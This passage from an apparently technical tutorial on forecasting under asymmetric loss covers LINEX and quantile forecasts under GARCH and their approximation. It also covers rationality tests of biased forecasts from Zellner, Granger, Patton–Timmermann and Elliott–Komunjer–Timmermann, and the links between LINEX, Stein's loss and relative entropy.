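A constant correction can still be much better than none when calm and turbulent days are mixed. If the variance is 0.1 on half of all days and 1.9 on the other half, the average losses are 0.50 with the full correction, 0.60 with the constant one and 0.82 with none. A constant of about 0.60 does slightly better than the 0.50 derived from the average variance, because it protects more against the turbulent days, when most of the loss occurs.

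### Looking more than one step ahead

Christoffersen and Diebold's first proposition covers GARCH with normal surprises only for one-step-ahead forecasts. Tomorrow's variance is known today, but the variance for the day after depends on tomorrow's surprise. Given today's information, the return two days ahead therefore follows a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

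With LINEX, this can again make the expected loss infinite, as in the previous section. Two days ahead, the required average is finite only if a²αv is less than 1, where v is tomorrow's variance. For the trader, a²αv is about 0.35, so a best forecast exists and is −2.18%. Three days ahead, the average is infinite whatever today's variance is. There is always some chance that the second day's variance will be large enough to break the condition, and any chance of an infinite value makes the average infinite.

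The same calculation applies to one-day forecasts judged over many years. If the variance follows this GARCH model, the full correction has a long-run average loss of 0.5, while any constant correction, including zero, has an infinite average loss. This difference comes from variances far larger than any market has produced and from a loss that grows exponentially without limit. Two-slope linear loss avoids the infinite average because it requires only a finite mean.

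### Computing a forecast without a formula

For many combinations of loss and distribution, no formula gives the best forecast. If the forecaster can simulate outcomes from her model, she can compute each candidate forecast's average loss across them and search for the forecast with the lowest. When uncertainty changes over time, she would have to repeat this at every date, so a general rule is useful.

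Christoffersen and Diebold obtain one by treating the best forecast as an unknown smooth function of the current mean and variance, and approximating it by a quadratic:

dₜ ≈ β₀ + β₁μₜ + β₂vₜ + β₃μₜ² + β₄vₜ² + β₅μₜvₜ

They simulate a very long series from the model, which gives the mean and variance at every step, and choose the six coefficients that minimise the total loss over that series. Their third proposition states conditions under which the result approaches the best rule of this form as the simulation gets longer. When the loss depends only on the error, the first proposition implies that β₁ is 1 and that β₃ and β₅ are zero. For LINEX with a normal outcome, β₁ = 1, β₂ = −a/2 and the other coefficients are zero, so the quadratic is exact.

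For other losses, the best rule of this form may still be poor. Under two-slope linear loss, the correction is proportional to the standard deviation, √v. The quadratic that matches √v near a variance of 1 is

1 + (v − 1)/2 − (v − 1)²/8

At the trader's variance of 4.34, the quadratic approximation gives 1.28, while √v is 2.08. Above a variance of 3, the approximation falls as uncertainty rises. Fitting the coefficients to a simulation would distribute the errors differently, but no quadratic matches a square root everywhere. Adding higher-order terms or using a more flexible curve, as Christoffersen and Diebold suggest, would improve the approximation.

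The alternative is to approximate the loss. Christoffersen and Diebold published another part of the 1994 working paper in 1996, as *Further Results on Forecasting and Model Selection Under Asymmetric Loss*. There they replace the loss with a chain of straight segments. The slope of the loss is constant along each segment, so the condition for the best forecast becomes

Σⱼ sⱼ × P(error falls in segment j) = 0

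where sⱼ is the slope of segment j. The forecaster needs only the probabilities of intervals, which most software can calculate, and a search over a single number. With two segments that meet at zero, the condition gives the quantile from two-slope linear loss.

LINEX makes a good test because the best forecast is known. For a normal outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a = 1, it is −0.5. Joining points on the LINEX curve with straight segments one unit wide gives a forecast of −0.583. Segments half a unit wide give −0.521, and segments a quarter of a unit wide give −0.505.

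A chain with finitely many segments ends in a straight line on each side, so its expected loss is finite for any distribution with a finite mean, even when the expected LINEX loss is infinite. In that case, adding segments further out keeps changing the forecast, which therefore depends on where the last segment begins, much as it depended on an arbitrary cut-off in the previous section.

### What to model besides the mean

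A forecaster can focus on the mean under squared error, but with an asymmetric loss that depends only on the error, she also needs the variance at each date and, unless the distribution is normal, its shape.

Engle's calculation of the risk of a $1,000,000 portfolio on 23 March 2000 roughly shows how much each part matters. He calculated the 1% Value at Risk, the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1 day in 100. This is the best forecast of the next day's return, expressed as a loss, when overestimating the return is penalized 99 times as heavily per unit as underestimating it.

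| Method | 1% Value at Risk |
|---|---|
| Worst 1% of days over the past ten years | $22,477 |
| GARCH variance with normal surprises | $33,977 |
| GARCH variance with the observed tail of the surprises | $39,996 |
| Direct model of the 1% quantile | $38,228 |

The ten-year figure is calculated as if every day were equally risky, but the GARCH forecast of the next day's standard deviation was 1.46%, compared with an average of 0.83%. Allowing for this raises the figure by half, and allowing for the heavy tail adds several thousand dollars. (Engle's rounded inputs, 1.46% and a quantile of 2.844 standard deviations, actually give about $41,500.) Over the next year and a quarter, as share prices fell, losses exceeded the daily updated figure only once. Losses would have exceeded a perfectly calibrated figure about three times, so Engle's was slightly too high.

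The shape of the forecast error distribution can matter more than its changing variance. *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models* examines safety stock, the extra inventory a company holds in case demand exceeds its forecast. When suppliers deliver quickly, departures from normality matter more than changing variance, and the best method estimates the shape of the error distribution from past errors. When delivery takes longer, changing variance matters more and GARCH does better. GARCH can do better even if demand is independent from day to day, because forecasts of total demand over successive delivery periods share many of the same days.

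Engle reports convincing evidence that market declines are followed by more volatility than equal rises. The basic GARCH model misses this difference because it squares past surprises, so a 3% fall and a 3% rise have the same effect. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) allows for it by modelling moving quantiles with separate coefficients for positive and negative shocks. A forecaster with two-slope linear loss can use such a quantile directly, without first modelling the mean and variance.

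Anatolyev (2009), in *Dynamic modeling under linear-exponential loss*, takes the same shortcut for LINEX by modelling how the average of e^{−ay}, given current information, changes over time. The best forecast depends only on this average. He applies the method to growth in US national output. The disadvantage is that the average depends on a, so a user with different costs needs a new model.

Skewness is harder to track because it depends heavily on rare outcomes. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) lets both the variance and the skewness of US economic series change over time, and scores forecast distributions from 1975 to 2023 with extra weight on the lower tail. Letting skewness change improved the score by 36% for the price level but only 3.5% for output, and made the output score about 16% worse during the disinflation of 1981–83. The benefit of tracking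 skewness to a LINEX forecaster also depends on a. The correction for variance is proportional to a and the leading correction for skewness to a², so when a is small, changes in skewness matter much less to her than changes in variance.

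## Interpreting and testing forecasts that are biased on purpose

So far we have derived the best forecast from a known loss function. Outsiders usually see only a record of forecasts and outcomes, without the loss function, and want to know whether the forecaster used her information well. Economists traditionally checked whether her errors averaged zero, because they took the theory of rational expectations to require it. Zellner's 1986 note on biased predictors explains why a forecaster can fail this check even when she has used her information well.

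For a normal outcome with variance v, the LINEX forecast is av/2 below the mean. Its average error is therefore

E[Δ] = −av/2

A forecaster who removed this bias would raise her own expected loss. Zellner was surprised that so many studies treated bias as a sign of irrationality, since statisticians had long known that biased forecasts can beat unbiased ones even under squared error.

If the forecaster does use LINEX, her past errors also contain information about a. Zellner's estimator is

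â = −2 × (average error)/(average forecast variance)

If forecasts are 5 too low on average and have a standard deviation of 10, the estimate of a is 0.1. Zellner shows that the estimator is right on average for regression forecasts, but it can be very imprecise. When the regression coefficients are well known, the standard error of aσ is about 2/√m after m forecasts, or 0.45 after 20. The estate agent in the earlier sections had an aσ of 0.18, which would take about 500 forecasts to distinguish from zero.

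Zellner applied this reasoning to Victor Zarnowitz's 1985 review of forecasting records. Almost all the forecasters had underestimated inflation, and most had overestimated real economic growth. If they were minimising LINEX loss, *a* was positive for inflation and negative for growth. But Zellner pointed out that the period might have been unusual or the forecasters irrational, and that no one could tell from past errors alone which explanation was right. He wanted research into forecasters' actual loss functions.

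### Unbiasedness relative to a loss

The statistician Erich Lehmann had proposed a more general definition of unbiasedness in 1951. A rule δ is unbiased in Lehmann's sense if, for every true value θ and every other value θ′,

E[L(δ − θ) | θ] ≤ E[L(δ − θ′) | θ]

In words, the estimate is on average at least as close to the truth as to any wrong value, with closeness measured by the loss. Under squared error, this is the usual requirement that the average error be zero. Under absolute error, the estimate must be too high as often as too low.

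For LINEX, we can find the condition by treating θ′ as a variable and asking where the right-hand side is smallest. Its slope with respect to θ′ is

ab(1 − E[e^{a(δ − θ′)} | θ])

This has to be zero at θ′ = θ, so the requirement is

E[e^{aΔ} | θ] = 1

Zellner's corrected sample mean, x̄ − aσ²/2n, meets this requirement. Its error is normal with mean −aσ²/2n and variance σ²/n, and therefore

E[e^{aΔ} | θ] = e^{−a²σ²/2n + a²σ²/2n} = 1

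The corrected mean is unbiased in Lehmann's sense, although its average error is not zero. The plain sample mean fails Lehmann's test even though its average error is zero. With a single measurement, a standard deviation of 10 and a = 0.1, the plain mean is closest on average, as measured by LINEX loss, to a value 5 above the truth.

Any rule that satisfies the LINEX condition E[e^{aΔ}] = 1 must be biased towards the error with the smaller loss. Since e^{aΔ} is never less than 1 + aΔ, the condition implies that aE[Δ] cannot be positive.

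Lehmann's definition of unbiasedness holds the truth fixed and averages over samples. A Bayes estimate based on an informative prior will generally fail it, because the prior pulls the estimate in the same direction whatever the truth is. The Bayes estimate under LINEX loss instead guarantees that e^{aΔ} averages one over the possible truths, given the data. An outsider judging a forecaster needs this second condition, which depends on what the forecaster knew when she made the forecast.

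### Testing the slope of the loss

The optimal forecast makes the expected slope of the loss zero, given everything the forecaster knows. Granger turns this condition into a test. If the forecast is optimal, the slope of the loss at the error, L′(Δ), should average zero, and nothing the forecaster knew should help predict it.

For LINEX, L′(Δ) = ab(e^{aΔ} − 1). The tester calculates e^{aΔ} − 1 for each past forecast and regresses it on information the forecaster had when she made that forecast, such as her previous error or the forecast itself. The intercept and all the coefficients should be zero, apart from sampling error. If the forecasts are made h periods ahead, values of e^{aΔ} less than h periods apart may still be correlated, because the forecaster did not yet know the earlier outcome when she made the later forecast.

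The usual test of rationality, called a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, instead regresses the outcome on the forecast and checks for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For a LINEX forecaster with constant uncertainty, the slope is 1 but the intercept is av/2. If the uncertainty changes, the slope can also differ from 1. In the previous section's share-return example, the best forecast moves every day but the expected return does not, so the slope is 0 and the optimal forecast appears to have no predictive value.

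Granger's test requires the tester to know the loss, and under LINEX it can also require a very large number of forecasts. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with constant variance and the forecasts are optimal. If aσ is 1, the standard deviation of e^{aΔ} is about 1.3, so the average over 100 forecasts has a standard error of 0.13. If aσ is 3, the standard deviation is about 90, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take more than 800,000 forecasts, because nearly all of the expected value comes from rare overestimates that a typical record does not contain.

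### Which properties of a good forecast survive

Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean and its errors average zero. Errors from successive one-step forecasts are uncorrelated, and for a stable series the error variance never falls as the forecast horizon grows. Timmermann and Patton (2003), in *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, show that each of these properties can fail when the loss is asymmetric and the series is nonlinear.

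The failure of the last property is the most surprising. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, use a series whose mean is always zero but whose standard deviation switches between 0.5 in a calm state and 2 in a turbulent state. The chance of staying in the same state next period is 95% for the calm state and 90% for the turbulent one. The table shows the results under LINEX, with a and b equal to 1, when the forecaster knows today's state.

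| Steps ahead | Forecast if calm today | Forecast if turbulent today | Variance of errors | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | −1.91 | 2.03 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.54 | −1.83 | 1.87 | 0.97 |
| 10 | −1.03 | −1.40 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| Very many | −1.17 | −1.17 | 1.50 | 1.17 |

This forecaster does better ten steps ahead than one step ahead if judged by the variance of her errors. The mean of the series does not respond to today's state, but her short-range forecasts respond strongly to it, which increases the variance of her errors. The one-step errors also have a correlation of 0.22 from one period to the next.

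Patton and Timmermann prove that other properties survive. The slope of the loss stays unpredictable, and for a stable series the average loss never falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. The second result holds only on average over all states. From a turbulent state, the expected loss falls from 1.91 one step ahead to 1.83 two steps ahead, because the turbulence may have passed by then.

They also find a way to restore the familiar properties by changing the probabilities. Multiply the probability of each possible error by L′(Δ)/Δ, then rescale so that the new probabilities total one. Under these new probabilities, the errors of the best forecast average zero. The proof takes one line, because

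(L′(Δ)/Δ) × Δ = L′(Δ)

and the slope of the loss already averages zero at the best forecast.

For the three-point belief in the earlier sections, with a = 1, the LINEX estimate is 0.63.

| True value | Error | Original probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.63 | 0.400 | 0.615 |
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.350 | 0.323 |
| 5 | −4.37 | 0.250 | 0.062 |

The average error is −0.97 under the original probabilities and zero under the new ones, which give more weight to overestimates. Patton and Timmermann compare this with asset pricing, where analysts adjust probabilities for risk and then treat investors as indifferent to it. The adjustment helps explain a biased forecast, but checking that the average error is zero under the new probabilities is the same as checking Granger's condition and still requires knowing the loss function.

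### Testing without knowing the loss

A tester who does not know the loss can still test the forecasts by assuming more about the series. Suppose only the mean of the outcome changes over time and the loss depends only on the error. The best forecast is then the mean plus a constant. Patton and Timmermann point out that the forecaster's errors may be biased, but they should not be predictable from information the forecaster had at the time. The tester can therefore run the ordinary regression of errors on past information and ignore the intercept.

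If the variance changes too, the loss must also be homogeneous, as two-slope and two-weight losses are. Each error divided by its standard deviation is then unpredictable.

Patton and Timmermann derive another test that does not require an estimate of the standard deviation. Under either set of assumptions, the best forecast is the same quantile of the outcome's distribution every time, even if the tester does not know which one. The chance of an overestimate should therefore stay constant. If a forecaster's predictions are too high 30% of the time overall but 60% of the time after a recession, she has ignored relevant information.

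An optimal LINEX forecast passes this quantile test only when the variance is constant. With a = 1 and a normal outcome, the best forecast is too high 31% of the time when the standard deviation is 1, but only 15% of the time when it is 2.08. A tester who assumed a homogeneous loss could therefore wrongly reject a rational LINEX forecaster.

Patton and Timmermann applied these tests to the median forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. From 1983 to 2003, the median inflation forecast was too high by an average of 0.35 percentage points, more than four standard errors from zero. But they found no sign that the variance of the errors changed or that past errors predicted later ones. For growth in nominal output from 1968 to 2001, the median forecast was too low by an average of 0.17 points. The variance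 of those errors did change, so Patton and Timmermann used the tests that allow for it and again could not reject optimality.

These results are hard to reconcile with Zellner's reading of Zarnowitz. LINEX could explain both records only if a were positive for the earlier forecasters, who underestimated inflation, and negative for the later median forecast, which overestimated it. It seems simpler to suppose that forecasters were surprised when inflation rose in the 1970s and again when it fell. But forecasters who are slow to learn should make correlated errors, and Patton and Timmermann found none in the later period.

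### Estimating the loss from the forecasts

Another approach is to assume a family of losses and estimate from the forecasts which member the forecaster was using. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) do this for the two-slope and two-weight losses described earlier. In both families, the only unknown is the level of the best quantile or expectile, c₋/(c₊ + c₋), written q from here on. It is 0.5 for a symmetric loss and lower when overestimates cost more than underestimates.

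In the simplest case, the estimates need only arithmetic:

two-slope loss: q̂ = (number of overestimates)/(number of forecasts)  
two-weight loss: q̂ = (total size of overestimates)/(total size of all errors)

If 5 forecasts out of 20 are too high, the two-slope estimate is 0.25, which makes overestimates three times as costly as underestimates.

This calculation always produces an answer, so it cannot test rationality by itself. A test also needs information that the forecaster had at the time, such as her last error. Each added variable gives another condition that q must satisfy. In a simple version, the tester could estimate q separately for forecasts made after good years and after bad years. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, no single q fits and the forecaster fails the test. Elliott and colleagues combine all the conditions using the generalized method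 of moments, which chooses the q that comes closest to satisfying them together and then measures how far it is from doing so.

They applied the method to forecasts of government budget balances for the G7 countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts ran from 1976 to 1995, giving 20 for each country at each horizon. Those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covered four of the countries and were about as numerous. For Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, the IMF's forecasts for the current year were too pessimistic in 15 or 17 years out of 20. The two-slope estimates of q from those counts are 0.25 and 0.15, so the loss from an optimistic error would have to be three to six times the loss from a pessimistic one.

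Elliott and colleagues tested rationality and symmetric loss as a joint hypothesis, and rejected it at the 5% level in 36 cases under absolute error and 40 under squared error. When they allowed q to vary, they rejected rationality in only seven cases for each type of loss. Many of these tests use the same forecasts, so they are not independent.

Michael Artis and Massimiliano Marcellino had used the same data to reject rationality for the IMF's forecasts of France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the US. They estimated the asymmetry of a two-weight loss, then tested the forecast errors as if that estimate were exact. Elliott and colleagues object that this ignores the estimate's uncertainty, which is large with 20 observations. Once they allow for it, they find evidence against rationality only for France and the UK. The objection is sound, but allowing for more uncertainty also makes it harder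 to detect forecasters who are irrational.

### What 108 forecasters revealed

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) applied the method to individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They studied one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US nominal output growth between 1968 and 2004, and kept the 108 forecasters who had made at least 20 forecasts. Of these, 90 forecast too low on average. The mean shortfall was 0.60 percentage points at an annual rate.

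They assumed two-weight squared loss and repeated the tests with seven sets of past information. If all the forecasters were rational and had the assumed loss, a 5% test would reject about five of them by chance.

| Information used, besides a constant | Rejected with q fixed at 0.5 | Rejected with q free |
|---|---|---|
| Last error | 30 | 14 |
| Last two errors | 38 | 7 |
| Size of last error | 19 | 5 |
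| Last change in growth | 24 | 3 |
| Forecast change in growth | 36 | 14 |
| Last error and last change in growth | 35 | 6 |
| Last error, last change and forecast change | 56 | 9 |

Elliott and colleagues conclude that the assumption of symmetric loss caused most of the earlier rejections. The table mostly supports this, although two of the sets still reject 14 forecasters. It's hard to say how surprising that is, because all the forecasters predicted the same economy and tended to be wrong at the same time.

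The asymmetry they needed was modest. Most of the estimates of q were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, an overestimate costs one and a half times as much as an equal underestimate. Under two-weight loss, the average error of the best forecast is

E[Δ] = (2q − 1)E|Δ|

so a q of 0.4 makes forecasts too low by a fifth of the average absolute error.

The same formula shows how the usual regression goes wrong. If q is not 0.5, any variable that helps to predict the size of the errors will also seem to predict the errors themselves, so a rational forecaster can appear to have overlooked it. The usual tests can also miss real mistakes. Suppose a forecaster's costs call for a forecast 5 below the mean, but she believes the mean is 5 higher than it is. Her errors will average zero, and she will pass the usual test of bias. Elliott and colleagues calculate that the standard test can miss inefficiencies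 as large as 3.5 standard errors if the loss is asymmetric enough.

Test results also depend on the choice of outcome data, because governments revise output figures for years. Under squared error, a simple test of bias rejected unbiasedness for 10 of the 108 forecasters using early official figures, and for 29 using the fully revised ones. Some apparent bias may therefore come from revisions that no forecaster could have predicted.

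### Central banks and finance ministries

*The Prudence Bias*, a master's thesis by Pedro Sousa (2021), extends the method to four official forecasters: the European Central Bank, the US Federal Reserve, the European Commission and the US Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. Sousa studied their forecasts of real growth and inflation one and two years ahead.

All four institutions tended to overestimate growth. The central banks underestimated inflation, while the two fiscal authorities overestimated it, though the fiscal authorities' estimated losses were closer to symmetric. Sousa interprets this to mean that overestimating inflation is worse for a central bank than underestimating it, and that the reverse is true for a fiscal authority.

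The comparison is suggestive, but the central-bank data run from 1999 to 2015 and the fiscal data from 1975 to 2019. The fiscal data include the high inflation of the 1970s and its later decline, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect the periods covered. Sousa used figures released a few quarters or a year later instead of the latest ones, which can exaggerate the asymmetry.

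A government also has reasons to publish a high growth forecast that are unrelated to its loss from forecast errors. Higher expected growth implies more tax revenue, which makes a budget look more affordable. The IMF and OECD forecasts raise the same problem, since both organisations depend on the governments whose budgets they assess. Elliott and colleagues chose those forecasts partly because political pressure could make the organisations' loss functions asymmetric.

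### Can a flexible loss excuse any bias?

If a researcher can explain every biased forecast by choosing a suitable loss, the claim that forecasters are rational has very little content. This objection is correct for bias alone, and we can prove it for LINEX. Suppose a record has at least one overestimate, at least one underestimate and a nonzero average error. The sample average of e^{aΔ}, as a function of a, equals 1 at a = 0, where its slope is the average error. It curves upwards everywhere and grows without limit in both directions, so it equals 1 at exactly one other value of a. At that value, the forecasts satisfy the LINEX condition perfectly.

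For example, errors of −2, −1, −1 and 1 satisfy the LINEX condition that exp(a × error) averages 1 when a is about 1.19. The calculation uses only the errors, so it gives the same value whether or not the forecaster considered costs.

The joint test can still reject forecasts that use information inconsistently. If someone forecasts 2% growth every quarter, some q will account for her average error. But if growth tends to persist, her forecasts will be too low more often after strong quarters than after weak ones. No single q will fit both cases, so with enough data the test will reject her forecasts.

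The test cannot distinguish a consistent response to unequal losses from a consistent mistake. If uncertainty never changes, a forecaster who subtracts half a point because she fears overestimates produces the same record as one who subtracts it because her model is wrong. The two are easier to tell apart when uncertainty changes, because a correction for unequal losses grows with uncertainty while a fixed mistake stays the same. In the survey data, adding the size of the last error to the test led to five rejections with q free, about as many as chance would produce. This is mildly encouraging for the two-weight loss, but one past error is a poor measure of current uncertainty.

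Failing to reject is also weak evidence when records are short. Elliott and colleagues say that their tests have limited power to detect inefficient forecasts in samples of this size. A more flexible loss makes the problem worse. Patton and Timmermann also estimated losses in which the asymmetry depends on the level of inflation or growth, using six parameters and 84 or 133 quarters of data. They could not reject optimality under these losses either. The estimated loss for growth penalizes overestimates more when growth is high, but large underestimates more when growth is low. Their explanation, which is plausible but which they proposed after seeing the curve, is that overexpanding in a boom and cutting back in a slump both cause large losses.

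Strategic reporting is harder to rule out. Elliott and colleagues cite models in which forecasters care mainly about how clients judge their ability and may not publish an unbiased report of what they know. The survey keeps its members anonymous, which should weaken this motive, but Elliott and colleagues think members probably submit the same forecasts they give their clients. If so, q reflects the rewards for publishing a number as much as the losses from acting on it.

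A smaller dataset, the Livingston survey, records where forecasters work. Elliott and colleagues found that the estimates for six academics were closer to 0.5 than those for 12 industry forecasters and 15 bank forecasters. At the 10% level, they rejected rationality with symmetric loss for none of the academics, one industry forecaster and six bank forecasters. They take this as a hint that differences in costs help explain the biases. But bankers also have clients to impress, so strategic reporting would explain the pattern equally well.

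Evidence from outside the forecasts could distinguish between these explanations. In their 1990 test of the rationality of price forecasts, Michael Keane and David Runkle accepted that unequal costs could justify bias, but they rightly required evidence that the forecasters had such costs. Elliott and colleagues likewise call for data on the costs of errors of different signs and sizes. A researcher could ask forecasters about their costs, as Cain and Janssen asked their estate agent, and then check whether the answers predict the bias. An estimated q of 0.4 would be more convincing if the forecasters had separately said that overestimates were one and a half times as bad as underestimates.

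### What a published number means

Readers cannot work out the growth an institute expects from its forecast unless they know both its loss function and its uncertainty. Suppose an institute forecasts growth of 2%, and its uncertainty is normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the institute reports its mean, it expects growth of 2%. If it uses LINEX with a = 1 per point, its mean is 2.5%, and if it uses a = −1, its mean is 1.5%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, those last two means become 4% and 0%.

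This also makes disagreements between forecasts hard to interpret. Sousa points out that institutions with the same beliefs can publish different forecasts because their loss functions differ. Two institutions with different beliefs and different loss functions can also publish the same forecast.

Gneiting argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or name the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile. If they name a target, the evaluator should use a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports that target. Otherwise forecasters have to guess how they will be judged, as in his simulation with the optimist and the pessimist.

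Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, give an example in which an evaluator can determine which model ranks first by choosing the loss afterwards. One model predicts medians and another predicts means, and the outcomes have a skewed distribution. The first model does better under absolute error and the second does better under squared error. They also distinguish ranking models from checking whether a single model hits its stated target. Forecasts of the median should be too high about half the time, and forecasts of the mean should have errors that average zero. For a target defined by LINEX, e^{aΔ} should average one, where Δ is the forecast error.

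Forecasters can explain a deliberate bias in advance by stating which percentile they are targeting. A forecast labelled "40th percentile" should be too high 40% of the time, and readers need to question the forecaster's motives only if it isn't. But a reader for whom underestimates are worse than overestimates may want the 70th percentile, and can't work it out from the 40th without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

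## How LINEX is related to information and entropy

A LINEX forecast depends on both the forecaster's uncertainty and the losses she assigns to errors. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which depends on neither those losses nor the size of the unknown quantity. Several exact identities nevertheless connect entropy with LINEX. They support different conclusions because some concern the distribution of the data, some the forecaster's belief, and some the loss function.

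### Entropy and relative entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure uncertainty in communication systems. For a distribution P with probabilities p(x), it is

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is the average surprise, where the surprise of an outcome x is −log p(x), which is large when x is improbable. With natural logarithms, a 50% chance of rain has an entropy of 0.69, a 90% chance has 0.33, and certainty has 0.

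Entropy depends only on the probabilities. The belief from the earlier sections, which assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the values 0, 1 and 5, has an entropy of 1.08. Changing the 5 to a 50 raises the variance from about 4 to 460 but leaves the entropy at 1.08.

Relative entropy compares two distributions:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If Q gives rain a 90% chance and P gives it 50%, then

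KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The reverse, KL(P‖Q), is 0.51. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights for the average.

If someone sends daily weather reports in binary code, entropy with logarithms to base 2 is roughly the shortest possible average length of a report. KL(Q‖P) is the average extra length if the weather follows Q but the sender designed the code for P, about half a binary digit a day in this example. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.

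### Stein's loss is LINEX in logarithms

Suppose the lifetimes of a component follow an exponential distribution with mean θ, and an engineer estimates the mean as δ. The density at lifetime x is (1/θ)e^{−x/θ}, so the logarithm of the estimated density divided by the true one is

log(θ/δ) + x/θ − x/δ

Under the estimated distribution x averages δ, and therefore

KL(estimated‖true) = δ/θ − log(δ/θ) − 1

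This is Stein's loss, one of the ratio-based losses described earlier. With u = log δ − log θ, it equals e^u − u − 1, which is LINEX with a = 1 and b = 1. The loss is 0.31 when the estimate is twice the true mean and 0.19 when it is half the true mean.

The entropy of an exponential distribution is 1 + log θ, so an error in log θ is also an error in the entropy. Kourouklis (2026), in *Brown's loss function and estimation of the scale parameter and the entropy*, uses this relation for a wide class of distributions. If one estimator of a scale parameter is better than another under Stein's loss, then taking the logarithm of each and adding a known constant gives two estimators of the entropy, and the first is also better under LINEX. Several earlier papers had treated the two problems as unrelated and proved the results for each separately.

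The version for a normal variance is almost the same. If two normal distributions share a mean and have variances s² (estimated) and σ² (true), then

KL(estimated‖true) = ½(s²/σ² − log(s²/σ²) − 1)

This is LINEX applied to the logarithm of the variance, with a = 1 and b = ½. The same loss has a = 2 when written in terms of the logarithm of the standard deviation, which is half as large. The engineer's asymmetry parameter therefore depends on which of the two she reports.

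In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein used the matrix version of this loss to estimate the variances and covariances of several normal variables. They showed that the natural estimator, a multiple of the sample covariances, does not have the lowest worst-case risk. With two variables and ten observations, their alternative lowers the risk by about 3%. They say that similar results hold for a quadratic loss, but Stein could not find an explicit formula for the best estimator under that loss, so this loss also had the advantage of convenience.

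Stein called the loss "somewhat arbitrary" when he suggested it in 1956. *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* (2015) argues that it is less arbitrary than it seems, because it is twice a relative entropy and also appears in the standard likelihood-ratio test of a covariance matrix. These connections explain the shape of the loss, but not why relative entropy should measure the error or why the estimated distribution should be its first argument.

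The LINEX formula gives the best estimate under Stein's loss. Replacing θ with log θ and setting a to 1,

log δ* = −log E[e^{−log θ}], so δ* = 1/E[1/θ]

*Minimax Simple Bayes Estimators of a Normal Variance* (Maruyama, 2026) starts from the same expression for a variance. The usual estimator is the residual sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, n. Stein showed in 1964 that p further measurements with unknown means can improve it, because the variance is probably small if those measurements are all close to zero. Maruyama gives an explicit limit on how far a simple Bayes estimator can shrink the usual estimate and still be sure of beating it. With n = 10 and p = 5, the limit is a reduction of about 13%.

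### The order of the two distributions

Exchanging the two exponential distributions turns the ratio upside down:

KL(true‖estimated) = θ/δ − log(θ/δ) − 1

In logarithms this is LINEX with a = −1, so underestimating now gives the larger loss. Requadt and colleagues write Stein's loss in this form. They note that it becomes infinite as the estimate goes to zero, whereas squared error stays finite even at zero. The other version also becomes infinite there, but very slowly, and its loss is about 13 for an estimate a million times too small, compared with about a million for one a million times too large.

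The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, gives a loss of a similar form. If the true average count is θ and the estimate is δ,

KL(true‖estimated) = δ − θ − θ log(δ/θ) = θ(e^u − u − 1)

Here u is again log δ − log θ. The asymmetry parameter is 1 in logarithms, as for Stein's loss, but the scale b is now θ. This gives high values of θ more influence than a constant b would, which exactly cancels the downward correction, so the best estimate is the posterior mean.

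The table shows the best estimates of an unknown θ that is 1, 2 or 10 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The earlier comparison of ratio-based losses used the same probabilities.

| Distribution of the data | True distribution first | Estimated distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean θ and known variance | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Poisson with mean θ | 4.10 | 2.63 |
| Exponential with mean θ | 4.10 | 1.89 |

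For the normal mean, relative entropy is squared error divided by twice the variance, so the order of the two distributions makes no difference. With the true distribution first, the estimate is the posterior mean in all three rows. With the estimated distribution first, it is the geometric mean in the Poisson row and the harmonic mean, 1/E[1/θ], in the exponential row.

These three families are examples of exponential families, whose densities have the form

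p_η(x) = h(x)e^{ηx − F(η)}

Exponential tilting multiplies a distribution by e^{ηx} and rescales it to total one. Here η is the natural parameter, and the cumulant function F(η) determines the rescaling factor. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) proves that when the estimated distribution comes first, the best choice is the family member whose natural parameter equals the posterior mean of that parameter. The natural parameter is log θ for the Poisson distribution and −1/θ for the exponential, which gives the last column of the table.

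Within such a family, relative entropy is the gap between the cumulant function and its tangent. As Nielsen (2023), in *Divergences induced by dual subtractive and divisive normalizations of exponential families*, explains,

KL(p_{η₁}‖p_{η₂}) = F(η₂) − F(η₁) − (η₂ − η₁)F′(η₁)

LINEX is also the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The tangent to e^x at zero is 1 + x, and subtracting it from e^x leaves e^x − x − 1. The Poisson distribution gives the LINEX shape directly because its cumulant function is e^η.

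### The smallest expected loss

So far the distributions have described the data for a given θ. The next identity concerns the belief about θ itself. Write P for the posterior and P_a for its tilted version:

p_a(θ) = p(θ)e^{−aθ}/E[e^{−aθ}]

When a is positive, the tilt moves probability towards low values of θ, where a given estimate is more likely to be too high. The denominator equals e^{−ad*}, where d* is the LINEX estimate, so

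p_a(θ)/p(θ) = e^{a(d* − θ)} = e^{aΔ}

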